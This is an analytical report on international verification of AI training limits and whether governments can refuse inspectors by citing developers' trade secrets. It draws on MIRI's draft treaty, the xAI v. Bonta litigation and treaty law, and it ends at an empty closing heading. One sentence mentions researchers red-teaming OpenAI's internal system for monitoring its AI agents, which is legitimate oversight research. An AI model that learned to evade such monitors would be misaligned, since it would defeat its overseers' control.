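# Trade secrets as a reason to refuse international inspection of AI developers

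## What inspectors would ask for and what developers keep secret

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need some way to check that member countries keep their promises. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements rely partly on inspectors from an international body, who visit sites, look at equipment and records, and report back. Inspections would be difficult for AI because private companies do most of the work that an agreement would restrict, and much of what an inspector would want to see is information those companies hide from competitors. So a government may turn inspectors away, or show them less than they asked for, and cite its companies' trade secrets as the reason.

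A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because it is kept secret. A state makes a commercial secrecy claim when it limits or refuses inspection on the grounds that it must protect a company's trade secrets. The claim can be honest, but it is also the obvious excuse for a government hiding a violation, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is. Verification means checking whether a party keeps its obligations under an agreement. The inspectorate is the international body whose staff carry out the checks, and a developer is the company or body that trains an AI model.

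### How a developer makes a model

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions.

Developers set a model's weights through training. They start with arbitrary values, give the model a stretch of text and have it predict what comes next. A program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. This process repeats with new stretches, over an enormous amount of material. Developers usually begin with pre-training on general data, then use post-training to fit the model to particular tasks.

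The architecture is how the model's parts are arranged and connected. The dataset is the material the model learns from, and deciding what to leave out takes a good deal of skill. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

Developers guard most of this, though for different reasons. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. Architecture and training methods are know-how, valuable because they reduce the computation a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold cut on its own. A rival who learned the next such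 idea from an inspector's notes would get the same reduction without doing the research.

### What an agreement could limit

Compute is the easiest of these to limit because it takes physical objects to produce. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and the supply chain behind those chips is narrow: according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML builds. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, or about 10^15. The size of a run then follows from a short formula:

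operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can work out how quickly the site could cross a given limit. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4.

Inspectors can count operations without seeing most of the secrets. But a fixed limit on operations becomes less meaningful as methods improve. On the threefold trend, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about a third of that next year. A lasting agreement therefore has to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict the methods too, and inspectors would need to see the methods to enforce those restrictions. Drafters could also set limits by what a model can do in tests, which requires access to the model itself.

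### What exists in December 2026

No public record shows a binding AI agreement with international inspectors in force, and recent calls for international oversight suggest that none exists. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to build a multilateral framework within a year and establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The European Union can demand access to models under its own law, but that involves a regulator and companies, not one state inspecting another.

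The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is one of two voluntary texts that come closest to providing for inspection. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta are absent from the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Nobody is assigned to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the developer will. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, but the call has no rule for what counts as sensitive. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc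 (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and on access that seems right.

The other text is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". In early December six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, with SpaceX now on the list in place of xAI. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

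Under both texts, the developer lets in people it has accepted, on terms it has accepted. Foreign officials have no right of entry, so there is not yet any inspection for a government to refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. Such a refusal could arise only under arrangements that are still proposals.

### A full proposal: MIRI's draft agreement

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, believe that superhuman AI will most likely kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Under MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist today. The draft is still useful here because it sets out the terms article by article, including who may look at what.

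The draft's central rules limit training. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring, while post-training above 10^23 operations and any training above 10^24 would be forbidden. States would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the low threshold makes sense.

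For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer reports its code, its data and its estimated operations to the inspectorate, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve. The inspectorate then monitors the run, may ask for model data at set points, and may pause the run. It also checks that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Methods include architectures, data curation, training algorithms and ways of splitting work across chips, which is close to a complete list of what a developer keeps secret from its rivals.

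| What the inspectorate would see | What it would learn about compliance | What else it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a site | Whether the site could exceed a limit | The developer's capacity and, over time, its plans |
| Estimated operations | Which rules apply to the run | How much the developer thinks a model is worth |
| Training code | Whether the methods are on the approved list | Architecture and training methods |
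| Training data | Whether the report matches the run | Sources and selection of the dataset |
| Model data during the run | Whether the run is going as declared | Possibly the weights themselves |

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and their draft includes some protection against them. Access to a developer's data is logged and supervised. Inspectors might, for example, read the data at the developer's secure facility instead of taking a copy. The inspectorate must protect the information it holds from unauthorised access. When it tests new models, the detailed results stay secret by default, and its Director-General may release them only if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

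MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections when a party is suspected of cheating. At another party's request, neutral inspectors would examine a facility at short notice, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by unanimous consensus. Taken literally, this rule would let either country block a challenge inspection on its own soil. Both would keep the right to verify compliance through their own intelligence services, which slightly reduces the problem.

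A state that receives an inquiry about a possible violation has five days to respond. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles contains no exception for trade secrets, and by default a facility must shut down if the inspectorate cannot verify what its chips are doing. Under these rules, a developer would gain little if its government refused an inspection to protect trade secrets, because the facility's chips would have to stop running.

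### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

The pattern in the table predates AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that rival states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an arms race does both of them great harm, because of a problem with monitoring. It must show enough of a state's arming to assure the other side, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They called this the transparency-security tradeoff. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on competition to build superintelligence, applies the argument to AI and explains that a state may prefer to keep racing when no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

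Vaynman and Volpe argue that the tradeoff is more severe the more a technology serves both civilian and military ends, as AI chips do. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night, so an inspector has to examine what they are computing to tell the two uses apart.

Coe and Vaynman wrote about a state protecting its own security, so their account does not exactly fit trade secrets. A state that invokes trade secrets is speaking for a company. The company would bear most of the loss from a leak, while the whole state would benefit from any safety the agreement brings, so the government might weigh the two quite differently than the company would. Commercial and military secrets can also overlap. The weights of a very capable model may matter to an army as well as to shareholders, and a state that cites trade secrets may be protecting a military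 advantage.

The severity of the tradeoff depends on how much inspectors must see to get their answer. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared AI with three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to levels that nuclear arms control has already managed. One of those preparations is developing affordable methods for checking hardware while preserving privacy. Baker's conclusion depends on someone building these methods, so a state that refuses inspectors before then has a stronger case than one that refuses afterwards.

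### The example case

In a hypothetical dispute, State A belongs to an agreement that requires it to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, a limit a hundred times looser than MIRI's ban. Inspectors suspect an undeclared run at a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, which would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the site achieves 40% of top speed, it produces 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a run would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

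The inspectors ask to enter. State A refuses, and cites the trade secrets of developer D, which operates the site.

The calculation shows only what the site could do in a month. D may have spent the month serving customers, or training several models that each stayed under the limit. The inspectors need to know whether one undeclared run passed 10^26 operations. They could count the chips by walking through the hall, but that would not answer the question. The site's records of which jobs ran on which chips probably would, but they might also show a knowledgeable reader how D trains its models.

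State A has refused entry to inspectors. If it had never joined the agreement, it would have had no obligation to admit them, just as the United States and China breached nothing by staying out of the Paris Call. States that stay out can still face restrictions. Under MIRI's draft, they may not, without supervision, own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence.

State A could also have let the inspectors in but limited what they saw, for example by keeping the rooms that store weights closed or by blacking out D's settings in the records. This is called managed access when both sides agree to the limits and the inspectors can still answer their question. If the limits hide the answer along with the secret, the inspection fails even though the inspectors were let in.

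State A could also delay the inspection without ever refusing it. It could ask for a different team, question the paperwork, or say that D's lawyers need another week. Delay is the hardest of these responses to judge, because each request can be reasonable on its own. MIRI's draft allows five days for answering an inquiry, and in that time the chips at this site could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the limit. A month's delay is long enough for a whole new run. Meanwhile, D could delete the records or move the finished model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive.

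## What exactly is secret, and what a leak would cost

State A turned the inspectors away to protect "the trade secrets of developer D", a claim too broad for anyone to test. D holds many kinds of information, and a leak could cost it anything from almost nothing to a fortune, depending on the kind. The inspectors want only a few of these kinds. A government that makes the claim seriously can name the items it wants to protect.

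### What each secret is worth

Weights are the easiest item to price, because the cost of training sets their value. Developers rarely publish that cost. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, is no more specific than "millions of dollars". The example case allows a better estimate. The chips at D's site cost about $3 billion. If they last four years, a 29-day run uses up about 2% of their life, or $60 million. Electricity, salaries and failed experiments add to this, so training a model at the 10^26 limit costs at least $60 million.

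Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. An engineer can also work out most of the architecture from the file. But the loss shrinks quickly because training methods become about three times more efficient each year. If that trend holds, a rival could train an equal model for $20 million a year later, and for less than $7 million the year after that.

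Inspectors do not need a model's weights to check a limit on operations. To check a limit on what a model can do, they would have to test the model, but they could do that without copying it. Some developers publish their weights, so a state cannot refuse an inspection to protect those weights, although the code and data behind them may still be secret.

A thief can take an architecture without copying a file, because an engineer can describe the important idea in a few pages or remember it. If D had found something as good as the transformer, with its 7.2-fold saving, a rival without it would have to spend about $430 million to match D's $60 million run. D can sue over a stolen file, but the rival's engineers would still know the idea. D's advantage lasts until another laboratory finds or publishes the same idea, and nobody can predict when that will be.

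Training methods are worth about as much in total, but that value is spread over many smaller tricks. The methods include a record of what D tried and dropped, which would save a rival from repeating the same failures. Each trick is valuable only until rivals find it too. Inspectors need to see training methods only if an agreement restricts those methods, as MIRI's draft does. State A's agreement is based on a count of operations, so inspectors don't need to see D's training code.

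The valuable part of a dataset is its description, which is far shorter than the data. xAI argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately get the ones they lacked, that the size of its datasets would show them gaps in their own, and that its cleaning methods would reveal which data it thinks works best. How long this information stays valuable depends on the source. A rival can copy a public website in days, while a collection of private documents may take years to match.

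Inspectors do have one good reason to ask about size. Engineers estimate the operations in pre-training with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens of training data

Tokens are the short pieces of text, usually a word or less, that a model processes. Some architectures use only part of the model for each token, so the calculation counts only the weights in use. With a trillion weights in use, a run would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Inspectors could compare the operation count with the chip records, and they could still do most of the check if the developer gave them a range instead of an exact number.

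A rival could use D's chip-use logs, which record its jobs, to work out how large D's next model is and roughly when to expect it. That information has some value until the release and very little afterwards. The logs are small and easy to copy, and they are the only item here that the inspectors in the example case can hardly do without. Job names and settings in the same files could reveal D's methods, so D has a fair reason to hide those columns.

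Safety test results are probably the least valuable secrets to a rival. They describe what a model does, which customers find out anyway, and developers publish many of them. xAI pointed the court to its own published results as a better form of transparency. Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, since they show rivals what the developer is working on. A testing procedure can also be a secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes a hypothetical new and very efficient test that a competitor could rebuild once it knew the basic premise.

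### How AI secrets have leaked

A Google employee carried out the best-documented theft. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from its systems between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said the pages went to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. An early-stage Chinese technology company was courting Ding when the thefts began. The material covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, including chip blueprints that Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

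A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit China's government. He let the theft counts stand but described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

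So a feeble effort was enough to take more than 2,000 pages. That supports D's worry, but Ding had a staff account and most of a year. An inspector who spends two days reading chip records at D's site has neither of those advantages. One who takes the training code home could do harm much more easily.

Know-how also leaves with people who change jobs, and the law does little about it. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. Two of them had allegedly taken source code and other confidential material, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported her holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. California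 also rejects the argument, accepted in many other places, that a former employee will inevitably use what they remember. Some of D's methods may therefore reach its rivals within a few years whether or not an inspector visits.

A rival can learn from a model without breaking in or hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which any customer can collect. OpenAI complained in January 2025 that its models had been used this way by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The loss is real, but it comes from selling access to the public, so keeping inspectors out would not reduce it.

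Secret methods do deserve extra caution, because their theft can be hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that when an engineer takes manufacturing specifications to a competitor, a court can often infer the theft from the competitor's next product. A model trained with a borrowed method, however, may look like any other model. D might never be able to prove that a rival used what an inspector let slip, so a promise of damages after a leak would be worth little to it. It is therefore safer to keep inspectors away from methods they do not need.

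### How broad the legal definition is

Under American law, a trade secret must have commercial value, and its owner must actually guard it. Almost anything can qualify. Hattingh, a legal scholar, lists as examples research ideas, business strategies, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) and known methods a company has borrowed from another industry. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could count, if the developer hides it and a rival would benefit from knowing.

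Companies have long stretched the definition of a trade secret. Hattingh's examples include the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes and the diversity figures of listed companies. A company risks little by making a doubtful claim, because often only a court case settles whether the information qualifies, and most claims never reach court.

In 2025 New York, California, Michigan and Illinois considered bills requiring developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. As drafted, all four let developers black out whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. Developers had to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as they could without revealing the secret, and the bills gave officials no procedure for challenging one. The attorney general could ask for the full text in every state except California. Illinois and Michigan also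 wanted a yearly outside audit, though the developer would pick the auditor. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since become law, and both exempt trade secrets from publication (Hattingh 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

Hattingh proposed a fix that would also work for inspections. The developer would submit its redactions and the reasons for them to an official, who would check them against a standard. If the official objected, the developer could argue its case or suggest another way to disclose the important information. The United States already lets officials contest trade secret claims about hazardous chemicals.

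Sharing a secret does not destroy it, as long as the recipient has a duty to keep it. Many of xAI's employees know some of its secrets, and xAI cited the confidentiality terms they sign as evidence that the information is still secret. Officials can hold secrets in the same way. Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides under assurances of confidentiality, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court still treated the data as Monsanto's property and held the agency to those assurances. D would keep its trade secret after showing it to an inspector bound to silence, unless the inspector leaked or published it. State A therefore has to argue that a leak is likely, not just that the information is a trade secret.

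### A test in court: xAI v. Bonta

One developer has tried to turn a general claim of secrecy into a legal right to withhold information. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary has to address at least 12 topics:

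- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in ranges where a dataset keeps changing, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted or other protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and the dates of collection and first use
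- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also doesn't require developers to disclose model weights or source code, as CAIDP, a group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. A day later it posted a limited summary that it said gave away no secrets. In January it asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case ran, arguing that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The property argument rested on trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods for cleaning them. xAI described its precautions in detail: staff see only the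 datasets they need, for a limited time, and the company runs simulated break-ins.

xAI said much less about the secrets themselves. To show why sources matter, its motion gave the example of a developer that trains on court documents from a less obvious website, but did not say whether xAI does this. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, though he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. According to an account of the order in PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and had never alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes Bernal's objection to xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading".

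xAI's free speech argument also fell short. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely. xAI had to show that it was likely to win on this claim, and Bernal saw only a "distinct possibility" that it would. The vagueness argument failed too, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

Bernal ruled only that xAI had not earned an early block, and the company could still win with a more specific case. xAI appealed in March, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The trial court has paused its proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force. On appeal, xAI argues that even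 a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California answers that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

California may well be right about that. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, and OpenAI's groups its data under general headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Hattingh notes that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the filtering rule, and that detailed instructions qualify as trade secrets more easily than general descriptions. By the same reasoning, inspectors can ask for totals without asking for the instructions.

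State A has a harder case to make than xAI did in one respect, because inspectors would receive the information in confidence. AB 2013 requires publication to everyone, including rivals, which would end any secret in the summary. If xAI could not get the law blocked early on by describing its secrets in general terms, an inspectorate should not have to accept a government's claim that only cites "D's trade secrets".

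### Who already sees these secrets

Developers routinely share some of this information with outsiders. A cloud host that rents chips to a developer knows how many it uses and for how long, because it bills for them. Firms that license data to a developer know what it bought, and the contractors who write and grade answers for post-training see part of that data. Courts in copyright lawsuits have issued protective orders for AI training data. xAI cited one of these, from a case against OpenAI, as proof that the data is secret. But courts issue such orders so that the other side can use sensitive material without spreading it, so they are at least as good an example of controlled access.

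Governments and independent testers also get access to developers' systems. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In 2026 two researchers, from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, had deep access for three weeks to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord should get access next.

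If D gives similar access to a cloud host or an evaluator, State A cannot plausibly claim that no outsider may ever see the same records, but it can still object to these particular inspectors. OpenAI agreed to let its testers in, and a developer can usually sue a contractor who breaks a promise of confidentiality. D would not have chosen the inspectors, who may come from a country whose companies compete with it. The comparison with other outsiders is therefore strongest where inspectors accept the conditions D already sets for them, such as a rule like xAI's that staff see only what they need and only for a limited time. In the example case, D runs its own site and so has no cloud host, and its usage logs may never have left the company.

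### Sorting D's claims

Measured against the inspectors' question, whether one undeclared run passed the limit, D's secrets fall out as follows.

| What D wants to protect | Strength of the claim | What the inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unreleased models | Strong: costly to make and quick to copy | Nothing |
| Weights D has published | None | Nothing |
| Architecture and training code | Strong: D cannot undo a leak | At most, the number of weights in use |
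| Data sources and cleaning rules | Strong only where D can say what is distinctive | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Weak, because a range is enough | A range, as a cross-check |
| Job names and settings in the logs | Fairly strong: they may give away methods | Nothing, if D can show which jobs belong together |
| Chips used by each job, with start and end times | Weak: the value fades once the model is out | All of it |
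| Safety test results | Weak, apart from new test procedures | Nothing under this agreement |

D's strongest trade secret claims concern things the inspectors never asked for. They justify locking the room where D stores its weights and covering some columns in the logs, but they give State A no reason to keep the inspectors out of the building.

The two sides could disagree in good faith about the logs. D could have split one large run into twenty jobs of a few days each, all far below the limit. To add them up, the inspectors need to know which jobs continued from the saved weights of an earlier one. D might object that the pattern of stops and restarts shows how it trains. A rival would probably learn something from that pattern, but far less than from the code, and without it the inspectors cannot tell whether a run exceeded the limit.

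D could go further and claim that the run's existence is a trade secret. On Hattingh's reading of the definition, D might be right, since disclosing the run would reveal what D is pursuing and D has kept the run hidden. But State A had agreed to declare the existence of any run above the limit.

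## Whether a state can plead its companies' rights

State A refused entry to protect developer D's rights, not its own. Its plea has two premises and a conclusion:

- The agreement requires State A to let inspectors into D's site.
- State A's law protects D's trade secrets.
- State A is therefore excused from letting the inspectors in.

A state cannot use its trade secrets law to justify refusing an inspection it has accepted by treaty. Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which governs how states make and perform treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify failing to perform one. Otherwise a government could escape any treaty obligation by passing a statute. The one exception is that a state may challenge its own consent if it joined the treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude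 treaties. That might apply if a president bypassed parliament, but a trade secrets law doesn't determine who may conclude treaties.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so a US refusal would fall under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, but the result would be the same. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state has committed a wrong, even if the state's own law obliged it to act as it did. Under Article 32, a state also cannot cite its own law to avoid ending the breach or repairing the damage.

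The leading case somewhat resembles an inspection dispute. In March 1921 the steamship *Wimbledon*, carrying munitions for Poland, tried to pass through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to ships of all countries at peace with Germany. Germany refused because its neutrality orders banned arms shipments to Poland or Soviet Russia. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that Germany "could not advance her neutrality orders" against a duty it had accepted by treaty, and ordered it to pay damages. In 1932 the same court ruled, in a dispute over Polish nationals in Danzig, that a state cannot use its constitution to evade its international obligations.

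The rule can also protect the state. In the ELSI case (1989), an Italian mayor had requisitioned an American-owned factory in Palermo, and an Italian official later annulled the order. The ICJ treated the requisition's legality under Italian law as a separate question and found no breach of Italy's treaty with the United States. Likewise, if a court in State A ruled that the inspectors had asked D for too much, that would not prove they had exceeded the agreement.

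State A's other premise, that its law protects D's secrets, is also weaker than it sounds. Trade secrets law mostly punishes people who take or leak secrets improperly, and it seldom stops a company from showing its secrets to officials legally entitled to see them. Some statutes and treaties do forbid disclosure to foreigners, and these pose a harder problem. Where none applies, State A's best reply is to deny that the agreement requires the access the inspectors want.

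### When the treaty protects commercial information

The clearest model for that reply comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and since 1997 it has offered them an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors access to more places. The IAEA must arrange managed access when a state asks and must protect the state's confidential information, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020) from the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

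Article 7 of the model protocol allows managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. But the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A state that invokes Article 7 can ask for limits on an inspection without first proving that every object it covers is a trade secret. For example, a factory might cover a machine to hide its dimensions but let inspectors take samples nearby. But a state cannot cite commercial sensitivity to close the whole building if the inspectors have no other way to answer their question. In an AI agreement, the equivalent test would be whether the limits still allow inspectors to establish that no undeclared run exceeded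 10^26 operations.

Article 7 does not name anyone to settle disputes about whether the limits hide too much. Drafters of an AI agreement would do well to do so, because D and the inspectors could reasonably disagree about, for instance, whether the logs should show which jobs continued from saved weights.

A state that wants a right to refuse can negotiate for one. The United States did so in its version of the Additional Protocol, which excludes activities of direct national security significance. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* makes access subject to the government's rights "under the Additional Protocol" to limit it. Because the other side agreed to the exclusion, the United States does not breach the protocol by using it. If State A had secured a similar exclusion for commercial information, Article 27 would be irrelevant, but the agreement would be much less useful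 because any government could use the exclusion to hide a run.

### When the company refuses on its own

State A might reply that it wanted to admit the inspectors but D refused them entry. Whether that excuses State A depends partly on what it promised. A state with a duty of result must deliver an outcome, such as access to the site. A duty of effort, also called a duty of conduct, requires reasonable steps, so a state may meet it even if the inspectors never get access.

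The International Law Commission uses two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to illustrate the difference between a duty to take reasonable measures and a duty to achieve a result. In a case brought by an Austrian doctors' group, the court held that a state must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but cannot guarantee that they will. In *Colozza*, about an Italian tried in absentia, it required a result, a genuine chance of a fair hearing. Yet the judges also asked what more Italy could have done, so the distinction is not always clear. The Commission regards the distinction as an aid to finding a breach and attaches no separate consequences to it.

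Under the model Additional Protocol, a state must provide access to declared nuclear sites. For some other locations, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. A state also need only make every reasonable effort to report certain research that it neither funds nor controls, because a government may know little about what a private laboratory is doing. An AI agreement that applied this weaker duty to company-owned sites would apply it to most of the important ones.

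The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about ownership. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that each party has obligations for chemical weapons and production facilities anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. A similar clause on chips would stop State A from arguing that it had no responsibility for D's hall.

Whether D's conduct counts as State A's own is a separate question, called attribution. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did, because it had not exercised effective control over the particular operations. So the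 inspectors could not attribute D's refusal to State A just because D held government contracts, but they could if a minister had ordered D to lock the gate.

Under Article 11 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, private conduct also counts as the state's to the extent that the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. If State A's foreign minister told the inspectors that D had acted for State A and would keep its doors shut, that would probably meet the test.

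Even when D acts alone, State A may be at fault for failing to act. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and failing to end its occupation by students, although the students' nationality alone did not make Iran responsible for the initial seizure. State A would face a similar problem if it had a duty to provide access but did not use its police or courts against D. The example case does not depend on this argument, because State A's own officials refused entry, and the conduct of officials always counts as the state's.

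### Claiming that access was impossible or too dangerous

International law excuses a state's failure to perform an obligation when force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, makes performance materially impossible. A rebel seizure of the town around D's site might qualify, at least until the government recovered the town. A lawsuit by D would not, because State A can change its laws and could have done so before it signed.

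Tribunals apply the test for force majeure strictly. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. Two of them were later confined to a French Pacific island under an agreement between France and New Zealand, but France took them home early. France pleaded force majeure, and the tribunal held that this requires absolute and material impossibility, not just a heavier burden. A state also cannot plead force majeure if it caused the situation or accepted the risk. Any state that signs an AI agreement knows that private companies run the chips, so it should expect some of them to object.

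Necessity excuses a state that could meet its obligation but would suffer too much by doing so. Under Article 25, the refusal must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states. The state must not have contributed to the situation, and the treaty must not rule out a plea of necessity.

In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary had abandoned work on a Danube dam project, saying it feared ecological damage. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that necessity can be an excuse but rejected Hungary's use of it. The court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. This matters for inspections because a government claiming necessity would want to decide for itself whether its claim is valid.

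Financial loss alone is rarely enough to excuse a refusal. The Ottoman Empire blamed its finances for delaying a payment to Russia, but a tribunal found in 1912 that paying about six million francs would not have threatened the empire's existence. Similarly, losing the weights from a $60 million training run would hurt D without endangering State A. State A would have a much stronger case if a stolen model would help an enemy attack its power grid, but it would then be pleading security and should say so. Even that argument fails if the inspectors can do their work without access to the weights, because refusing inspection is then not the only way to protect them.

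### How American law handles chemical inspections

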